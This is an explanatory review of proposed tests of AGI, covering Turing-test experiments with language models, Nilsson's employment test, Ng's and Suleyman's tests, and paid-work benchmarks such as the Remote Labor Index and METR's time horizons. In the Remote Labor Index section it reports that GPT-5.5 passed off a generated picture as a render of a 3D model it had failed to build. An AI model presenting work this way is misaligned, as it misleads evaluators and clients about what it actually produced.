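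Expertise is an unlikely explanation because neither team recruited experts. Jones and Bergen also found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and their knowledge of language models or use of chatbots. Specialists might still do much better. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes a first round to find the people best at spotting machines, followed by a test with only those judges and no time limit.

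Neither team paid judges extra for being right, but the Canterbury judges were probably more attentive. They came in person, rehearsed and played one game. The San Diego participants kept switching between judging and being judged. Rahimov and colleagues think this could have confused them, and point out that nearly a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong. Careless guessing moves every score towards 50%, so it could have helped LLaMa to pass with the undergraduates, but it can't explain how GPT-4.5 reached 73%.

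Rahimov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a model about 400 times smaller than the LLaMa in the San Diego study, to test how much the setting matters. In their simple test, judges had a single two-minute chat and earned a flat $0.50. The stricter test lasted five minutes and had two chats, fixed roles and a quiz on the instructions. It also paid the judge and the human player another $0.50 each if the judge was right. When the model had a persona, judges were right 44% of the time in the simple test (18 of 41) and 71% in the stricter one (22 of 31). Because the tests differed in several ways, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the bonus.

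The model and its prompt may well matter more than any of this. The San Diego judges identified GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4-Turbo, as a machine 79% of the time when it had no persona. GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to pose as a student and to use "formal language" with frequent grammatical errors, a style very different from the slang that worked in San Diego.

### Later trials

Some of the credit for a pass may belong to whoever wrote the persona prompt. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen still credit the models with the result, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model.

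In a Finnish experiment in May 2026, described in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt for a Turing test. The model wrote a persona of a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes leaves sentences unfinished. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human player's answers, which may have helped the model.

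The researchers expected the model to fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language, but it passed. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68% if an undecided verdict counts as half right. Although the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, each judge asked only about five questions.

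The judges' main mistake was to trust colloquial Finnish. Sixteen of them took it as a sign of a human, in a total of 23 verdicts, and only two of those verdicts were right. In an earlier test among rock climbers, by contrast, a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, which is the kind of gap Kapor had predicted.

Machines have had less success in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time. AI judges averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%.

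Other researchers have changed the test's format. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, in which every participant was both player and judge. They found that people still sometimes mistook models for humans. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including captioning images and estimating colours.

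Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments could use expert judges, pay judges for correct verdicts, let them practice with feedback, and hold conversations of an hour or more. No trial combining these conditions seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### What a pass showed about the models

People who accept the same results still disagree about what they mean. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three positions: that language models have passed the Turing test and therefore show signs of intelligence, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they have not passed.

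Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't produce a pass, because in a three-party test the machine must seem more human than half of the people it is paired with. But such tricks can still sway judges. One Finnish judge asked both players what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The person suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. ChatGPT offered bland encouragement, but the judge chose it as the human because it left out a comma and used a slang verb form.

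The San Diego scores also depended little on ability. Judges found GPT-4o about as human as ELIZA, although GPT-4o could write working programs and explain university physics, while ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions. A change in instructions took GPT-4.5 from losing most of its games to winning most of them, without improving its reasoning.

The experiments showed that a model could take a stranger's place in a short text chat without the other person noticing. That matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of brief exchanges. But the result was a false pass as evidence of AGI, because the leading AI agents of 2025 still failed at nearly all the paid freelance projects that researchers gave them.

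## The employment test and the remote-worker test

Nils Nilsson wanted to judge AI by the useful work it can do. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that both tests measure machines against people, but only Turing's requires a machine to imitate them. A program that labels its translations as machine-made would fail the Turing test but may still translate well.

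### Nilsson's argument

Nilsson claimed that achieving human-level AI would necessarily mean that most of the tasks people do for pay could be automated. People do those tasks with ordinary human abilities, so a machine with the same abilities could do them too. Therefore, if machines can't do most paid tasks, nobody has built human-level AI.

Engineers might automate most paid tasks by building a different machine for each one, without any of the machines being generally intelligent. Nilsson's argument therefore supports the employment test as a necessary condition for human-level AI, but showing that the test is also sufficient requires a further argument.

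Nilsson illustrated the test with a sample of 22 jobs, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces. It includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. The sample came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to the slides for Nilsson's 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Progress would be the fraction of the jobs that machines could do acceptably. If they could do 300 out of 1,500, the score would be 20%, so the test can measure progress long before any machine passes it.

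Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was "far too difficult". He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

He also decided that the test should measure whether machines could do a job, not whether employers had given it to them. One reason, which MIRI quotes in a note to its 2013 essay, was that many jobs would probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had.

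Nilsson argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than special-purpose programs built one at a time. Such a system would start with a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning, and would learn the rest from teachers. In the history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) calls systems that can learn to use tools as people do "habile". A habile system could learn to use a spreadsheet instead of needing one built in.

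In 1996 Nilsson set a challenge that tests whether a machine can learn new tasks on the job. The challenge is to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building. The robot must do, or learn to do from instruction, any task that people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and moving parts. It must also work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought the builders could not anticipate every task, so the robot would have to learn some of them itself. The ban on reprogramming prevents engineers from adding those skills for it.

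### Vocational exams and trial projects

Nilsson's score depends on someone judging whether a machine does a job "acceptably". In the MIRI essay, Luke Muehlhauser suggested making a standard list of economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each. His example was the US commercial driver's licence, which requires a written exam and a driving exam. He thought this test was harder than the Loebner gold medal, the coffee test or the robot student test, and leaned towards it as his working definition of AGI.

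Exams are quicker than employing a machine for months, and different examiners can repeat them. But they have the same weakness as the bar exam. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that designers of human tests assume that everyone who takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a learner can recognise a pedestrian in a chicken costume, because any person who can see the road can do that. A machine might pass the same exam without having that ability.

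Job interviews have this problem too, so Steve Newman (2023), in an essay also called *Beyond the Turing Test*, proposed using another hiring practice, the trial project, and giving the AI work that takes a skilled person hours or days. A long project tests whether the AI can plan, correct its mistakes and use the kind of background knowledge an employee picks up on the job. Newman admitted he didn't see how to design a self-contained project for jobs with a lot of contact with colleagues or customers.

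### OpenAI's charter and the meaning of "most"

OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by work. It requires systems to outperform people, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. The systems must also be "highly autonomous", which seems to exclude a tool that needs a worker beside it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that the charter's definition has much in common with Nilsson's but doesn't explicitly emphasise generality.

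The charter's definition is not a test, because it names no jobs, judge or pass mark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that the definition leaves unclear which tasks count and what "most" economically valuable work means.

The second ambiguity can change the result. In an economy with 100 workers in ten occupations, one occupation might employ 55 people at $30,000 a year, and the other nine might each employ five people at $90,000. A system that can do only the nine smaller occupations can do 90% of the occupations, 45% of the jobs, and 71% of the work as measured by pay. It does "most" of the work if we count occupations or pay, but not if we count jobs.

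*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann's "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once AI could pass the test for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. The system in the example would qualify, although it couldn't do the jobs of more than half of the workers.

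### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Ng (2026) proposes a remote-worker test with a more definite procedure in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. Ng compares this to the position of a remote worker without a webcam.

A judge designs a work assignment that lasts several days and doesn't reveal it in advance. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls and receives feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

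Suppose on the first day the judge explains a shop's refund policy and plays recordings of good calls. On the second day, callers complain about late deliveries, and the candidate promises one of them a refund the policy doesn't allow. The judge points out the mistake. On the third day, another caller with a different story asks for a refund that breaks the same rule. The candidate's response shows the judge whether it has learned from the correction or only memorised the one case.

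The training period brings the test close to Nilsson's idea of an educable system. A candidate that already knows a lot about call centres has an advantage, but it must still learn the particular centre's rules. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, used call centres to illustrate what earlier AI lacked. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but moving it to call-centre support would have required significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data. They compared this to brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Ng doesn't say whether developers may alter their system during the test, so an organiser would do well to add Nilsson's ban on reprogramming.

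The live calls also partly solve Newman's problem with jobs that involve other people. The judge can have callers interrupt, change their minds or lose their tempers, which is hard to do in a written project.

Ng let the judge choose what to test, as in the Turing test, because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to benchmarks whose questions are fixed in advance. He dropped the requirement to deceive the judge because the Loebner Prize had rewarded programs for simulating human typing errors. He also wanted to counter hype. He thinks businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters usually define it much less strictly than the public does, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund. He would welcome a competition in which every AI system failed, because it would lower expectations.

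Ng doesn't specify the number of assignments, and a single one can't show much about breadth. Suppose a system can do 70% of remote jobs and the judge picks jobs at random. The system will pass one assignment 70% of the time, but it will pass ten in a row only 3% of the time. A system that can do 95% of remote jobs will pass all ten 60% of the time. Using ten assignments would make the test much more informative but also expensive, since each would take several days and require a judge and human professionals for comparison.

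The phrase "as well as a skilled human" needs a margin too. A system exactly as good as the professionals would do worse than a randomly chosen one about half the time, and if it had to win five such comparisons in a row, it would fail 97% of the time. Under a fairer rule, several professionals would do the same assignment, and the system would pass if its work fell within their range.

### Suleyman's money-making test

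Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed judging an AI by its success in a market. In his "Modern Turing Test", described in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), an AI receives $100,000 and an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and delivery companies, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People could still approve some of its decisions, open a bank account and sign documents for it.

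In Ng's test, a judge assesses how well a candidate does the work assigned to it. In Suleyman's, the AI must decide for itself what work to do, and its score is the money it makes, so nobody has to judge its product designs or emails. Suleyman thought in 2023 that a system able to do this might be as little as two years away.

The score is less objective than it looks. Suleyman doesn't say whether the $1 million is sales or profit. A trader who buys $100,000 of stock and resells it at cost, ten times over, has $1 million in sales and no profit. Luck can also affect the result. If a mediocre system had a 1% chance of producing a hit product by luck, a developer who ran 200 copies would have an 87% chance of at least one success to announce. A rule that counted every attempt would prevent this.

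False fails are even easier to find, since most people couldn't turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. This is less of a problem for Suleyman, who wanted to detect what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", rather than to find out "whether the machine is intelligent as such". Artificial capable intelligence is a stage between today's AI and AGI, at which systems can achieve complicated goals in the world with little supervision.

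*Pathways to AGI* mentions another financial criterion, from leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a figure of $100 billion. A company's profits depend on its prices and competitors as well as on what its system can do, so a company with a very capable system could miss a target like this because a rival sold the same service for less.

### Many narrow systems could do the jobs between them

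Suppose a company wrote 1,500 programs, one for each job in America's Job Bank. Together they would score 100% on Nilsson's test, though none of them could do a second job. Requiring a single system would do little to prevent this, because the company could add a program that sent each request to the right one. Muehlhauser called a system assembled from the best narrow programs a "Kludge AI". He thought one built in 2013 would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, but in principle engineers could keep adding programs until it covered every job on the list.

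The best reply is to test the system on a job that its developers didn't know about. The 1,500 programs would be useless for job 1,501, whereas an educable system could start training for it. Adams and colleagues likewise require that programmers not change an AGI system for each new task, though the system may change its own structure, even dramatically, as it learns.

Large language models have changed the objection, because a single model can now attempt most jobs that people do on a computer. But its developers can still train it heavily on the jobs in a well-known test, and it may then do much worse at others. So the list of jobs should also stay secret when the test is used on language models.

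The objection doesn't matter for some purposes. The economic definitions that Aguilera Briones reviews allow "a system, or collection of systems". Losing a job to one of 1,500 narrow programs also leaves a worker no better off than losing it to an AGI.

### Jobs change when machines do part of them

A machine rarely takes over a job without changing the rest of the workplace. Davis points out that new technology often transforms the whole process. José Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, expects AI to transform work first, creating new tasks for people to do alone or share with machines. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the economist David Autor argues that when machines take over some tasks, they raise the value of the tasks that only workers can supply.

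It is hard to say how much of a job a machine can do. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks and a system can do nine of them. The system can do 90% of the tasks but cannot do any job in full, and if the tenth task is what customers mainly pay for, people may do more of it than before.

The list of jobs also goes out of date. Autor reports that agriculture's share of American employment fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, mostly because of new technology such as automated machinery. A tester still using the jobs of 1900 might credit machines with more than a third of all work, even though farm machinery such as tractors is not a step towards general intelligence.

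Updating the list creates the opposite problem. Suppose there are 100 jobs and machines learn to do 60 of them. The people who did those 60 move into new jobs that machines can't yet do. On the old list, the machines score 60%. On an updated list of the jobs people still hold, they score zero. They would score zero after every such round of automation, however capable they became.

One solution is to fix the list of jobs at a particular date. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold that forecasters often use, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. This gives everyone the same target, though it gradually becomes outdated. Testers could add a separate sample of jobs created since then. These would also help to expose a Kludge AI, because nobody could have built narrow programs for them in advance.

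### Law, trust and cost

Newman considers defining human-level performance at a task as the level at which employers no longer hire people to do it. This definition is hard to game with a clever demonstration, but he sees several reasons employers might still hire people after a machine can do the task. They may be slow to change or may distrust a machine whose strengths and weaknesses are unfamiliar. The law may require a licensed person to do medical or legal work. The task may also be part of a larger job that machines can't do. Even without these obstacles, employment figures would lag behind the machine's abilities.

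All of these produce false fails, which Nilsson's rule avoids by testing capability instead of adoption. Mann's test avoids only some of them. It hides that the candidate is an AI, so an employer can't reject the candidate out of prejudice against AIs, but an AI still can't produce a medical licence.

Cost is more difficult, because many economic definitions include it on purpose. AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes human-level AI at any price from AI that could replace a worker, and warns that it is hard to infer how soon the second would follow the first. Suppose a day's work costs $2,000 when a system does it and $300 when a person does. If the system's cost halves every year, it will fall to $250 after three years. The system will then start to pass a test that requires it to be cheaper than a person, without having become any more intelligent.

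A low price can also produce a false pass. As Aguilera Briones notes, workers can lose their jobs to a system that doesn't match their abilities but is cheap and easy to run on a large scale. A company might replace its support staff with a poor chatbot because the chatbot is nearly free. Newman guesses that quick, cheap, bad work will displace better work in relatively few jobs. Either way, a test of AGI should measure the quality of the work first and report the cost separately.

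### Work that needs a body

Nilsson meant his test to cover everything from unskilled labour to management. A remote-worker test covers much less. By a rough count, people could do eight of his 22 sample jobs mainly through a computer, including programmer, proofreader, paralegal and financial examiner. The other 14 need someone on site, for example to wash dishes, guard a building or help a patient out of bed. An AI that could do every remote job but no others would score about 36% on Nilsson's sample.

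Suleyman is less troubled by this because he thinks most of the world's economic output passes through screens in some way. But much physical work also involves screens. A roofing firm, for example, takes bookings and sends invoices by computer, though its workers still have to repair the roofs in person.

If AGI means matching people at intellectual tasks, leaving out physical skill is reasonable. *A Definition of AGI* excludes motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. But physical jobs also involve thinking that a remote test may miss. A small-engine repairer diagnoses a machine by its sound and feel, and a home health aide may notice that a client has stopped eating. A tester could separate this thinking from physical skill by letting the AI watch through a camera and direct a person who has steady hands but doesn't know the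 trade.

### No single person can do every job

Nilsson's reply that "humans do all of those things" is true of humanity but not of any particular human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning as a standard of generality, partly because each person's competence reflects a narrow range of circumstances. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) illustrates the opposite mismatch with an imaginary product launch in which a company's new AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. Its makers explain that it is human-level AI and that most people can't do those things either.

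Muehlhauser conceded that his vocational exams were a bit "unfair", because he doubted that any one person could pass a long list of them. He defended them by arguing that an unusually skilled person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI with a near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep should be able to train itself for all of them much sooner.

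This defence assumes that the AGI has advantages no human has. AI Impacts points out that a machine at least as good as a person at every skill would in practice be much better at many of them, so it might look superhuman rather than human-level. A machine only as versatile as one very able person would fail Muehlhauser's test, even though it would count as AGI under any definition that requires only matching an individual.

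It would be fairer to ask whether the system can learn *any* job, with roughly the time and help a person would need, than whether it can already do *every* job. Ng's test comes close to this if the judge can choose from a wide range of work. The difference may not matter for long, because software can be copied. If a system can learn any one job, its owner can make 1,500 copies and have each learn a different one. Together, the copies would pass Nilsson's test, and this time passing would be good evidence of general intelligence, because the same system had learned all the jobs.

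### Whether paid work is the right standard

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats defining AGI by economic value as a choice about what matters, and uses Nilsson's test as an example. Looking after a neighbour's children for pay is a job on the test's list, but looking after one's own children is not, although both require the same abilities. Aguilera Briones says that economic value is not a cognitive property. He thinks the strongest defence of the economic definitions is that they measure what society cares about, because AGI would matter largely through its effect on work.

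The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) objects to replacing workers as a goal. He warns of a "Turing Trap", in which human-like AI concentrates wealth and power until the people without power can no longer improve their position. The employment test may still be accurate, but a famous test gives developers a target, and they would meet this one by making workers unnecessary.

Two other critics, the AI researchers Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, argued that human-level AI may be too modest a goal because programs already outperform people in many areas. They added that there is no shortage of humans, and that AI need not mimic people any more than aeroplanes mimic birds. Nilsson, who discusses their views in his 2010 book, replied that many human skills remained beyond machines. He expected researchers to keep trying to automate them because employers would want cheaper workers and because building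 models of the mind helps scientists understand the brain.

Demis Hassabis's Einstein test sets a higher bar than useful economic work. Nilsson's full list would presumably include physicists, but most physicists have successful careers without discovering anything on the scale of general relativity. A machine that did the job as well as they do would pass the employment test and fail the Einstein test. That pass would be a false positive if AGI has to match the greatest members of a profession, but not if it only has to match the typical member.

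## The Remote Labor Index and other measurements of paid work

Running Nilsson's employment test in full would mean trying a machine in more than a thousand jobs. Researchers have instead given AI systems samples of paid work and compared the results with what professionals produced. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, is close to a remote-worker test because most of its projects are real freelance jobs.

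### How the index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that require physical labour, teamwork or conversation with the client. They then hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, to supply samples of past work for about $41 each. After adding some projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video, architecture, game development and data analysis.

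Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished result. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633. The AI system receives the brief and the files, may not ask questions, and submits its own result. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that developers can't train on them.

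Three human evaluators then compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They give it 1 if it falls short, 2 if it is as good as the professional's, and 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of good judging than it seems, because people who reject nearly everything will usually agree. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

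The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They re-examined every AI result that the evaluators had accepted, and rechecked a sample of 50 comparisons without finding any wrongful rejections. But with such a small sample, the true rate of wrongful rejections could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate at the time.

Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often a second professional, working from the same brief, would have matched the first, so nobody knows whether a very good human freelancer would score 100% on the index or, say, 80%.

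### Redesigning an engagement ring

In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) in place of the emerald-cut one. The AI receives a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications. It must deliver a 3D model of the new ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier systems had. But according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded design, and a client would not have accepted the work as finished. The index gives no partial credit, so the project added nothing to Fable 5's automation rate.

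### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best system in October 2025 was Manus, an AI agent that completed 2.5% of the projects. The table lists later systems' results from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| System | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
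| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety now lists its score as 15.8%. No newer scores seem to have appeared by December 2026, so it isn't known how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

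If the 240 projects were a random sample of this kind of work, Fable 5's true rate would probably be between 12% and 21%. Chance therefore doesn't explain its lead over the systems of 2025, but it could easily explain the five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Some of the improvement came from a better harness. In the first evaluations, agents generally had an hour and up to $30 to spend on each project. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The spending limit had risen to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

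These changes can't explain everything. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first systems but still completed only about 4% of the projects. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 shared the same basic harness, although Fable 5 had three times the budget.

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects made up only 1.2% of what clients had paid ($1,720 of $143,991).

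### Why the projects failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons for rejecting work in about 400 of the first evaluations. The most common problem was poor quality, which affected 46% of the AI results. Of the results, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Some results had several of these problems.

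Many of the failures would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files. One agent made a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues think many agents failed because they couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when this required looking at a 3D model or playing a game. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

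Later systems made less obvious mistakes. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures from it. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from the 3D model. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have accepted it.

The index still needs human evaluators, partly because an AI judge overestimated the pass rates of newer systems. The Center for AI Safety built the judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human one. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human evaluators. It still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, so it may be useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether one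 has reached a pass mark.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

Brand and Burnham compare the index with two other benchmarks of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers three well-paid professions.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Type of work | Mostly design, video, audio and other media | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
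| Origin | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | People comparing two results | People comparing two results | An AI with a marking scheme |
| Top score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The GDPval score is the share of tasks on which experts judged the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and rated the two equal in 14%, so they chose the AI's work more than twice as often as the professional's.

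Such scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium one. Someone who had seen only one of these results might have thought that the model could do most office work or almost none, depending on which one they saw.

Neither set of tasks represents the whole economy. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing work because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes their scores lower than they would be for freelance work in general. They also left out customer service, tutoring and project management, which might have lowered the scores further. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter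 most, such as chip design and biology. It may track progress better, but it is a worse test of generality because it leaves out fields such as government and real estate.

### Why a high score would not show that a job can be automated

In all three benchmarks, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham point out that people at work often have to find out what the client wants, agree on the requirements and respond to feedback. In the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, somebody has also collected the necessary information beforehand. In APEX-Agents, the AI has to search through a disorderly set of files, including some about unrelated clients, but the task is still clearly defined.

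One GDPval task is to prepare a price quotation on behalf of a medical equipment manufacturer. The AI receives the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must look up the relevant international standards. An account manager doing this at work might also need to know that the customer complained about the last delivery, or that the factory can't supply one of the items until March. An AI could produce a perfect quotation for the benchmark without being able to find out such facts, which aren't in the spreadsheet.

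Brand and Burnham therefore think that AI systems with very high scores would change what workers do without replacing them. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results, as programmers already do with coding agents.

Anthropic, which makes unusually heavy use of its own AI, shows signs of what Brand and Burnham predicted. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Output per person had risen, but people had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic sells these agents, however, and is a poor guide to the average employer.

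Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having merely been trained to fit the test, would probably share many of people's general abilities and could therefore learn new jobs as they arose. This is close to Nilsson's idea of an educable system. But they concede that their index omits important kinds of remote work, so even a score of 100% would not show that an AI could do all of it.

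### Reliability over many tasks

A job also requires people to do one task after another, so a small failure rate can have large effects. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of its tasks and the results are independent. Its chance of completing twenty tasks in a row is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. It would have to succeed at 96.6% of tasks to have an even chance of completing all twenty, and at 99.5% to have a 90% chance.

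Real failures are rarely independent. Of ten equally common kinds of task, a system might always succeed at nine and always fail at the tenth, giving it a 90% success rate. An employer who never needs the tenth kind could rely on the system completely, but one who needs it every day would have to keep someone to do it.

Failures also matter less if the system detects them. If it detects every failed attempt and retries once with the same chance of success, its success rate per task rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing all twenty rises from 12% to 82%. The critic in the newer Remote Labor Index harness serves this purpose, but it can only help with mistakes it detects.

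Few employees complete every task correctly the first time either, so a fair test would compare the system's failures with an employee's, including how serious they are and how much they cost to fix.

### METR's task lengths

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures reliability differently, by estimating how long a task can be before a model becomes likely to fail. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a person needs.

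The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times out of five. If a model's predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks and 50% on five-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is five hours. Both horizons measure how long the task takes a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

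GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The best models of 2026 are hard to measure because METR has too few tasks that are difficult enough. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR had said in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it was working on raising this ceiling.

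Even if a model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, an employer could not necessarily leave it alone for two working days. The chance of completing twenty independent tasks in a row is about one in a million at 50% reliability and about 1% at 80%. Many jobs need reliability closer to 99%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to estimate one accurately.

The average also doesn't show how much a model's performance varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

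METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, so they work more slowly than an employee who already knows the project. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. When METR judged the quality of the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks, the agents did substantially worse.

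Task length may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index were no lower for projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled professional could write down quickly. METR's results therefore don't show that a model can do any remote task of a given length.

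### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to avoid some of these problems by giving models its employees' work and judging the results by the standards it applies to employees. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects, and models must gather context and use tools to complete them. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

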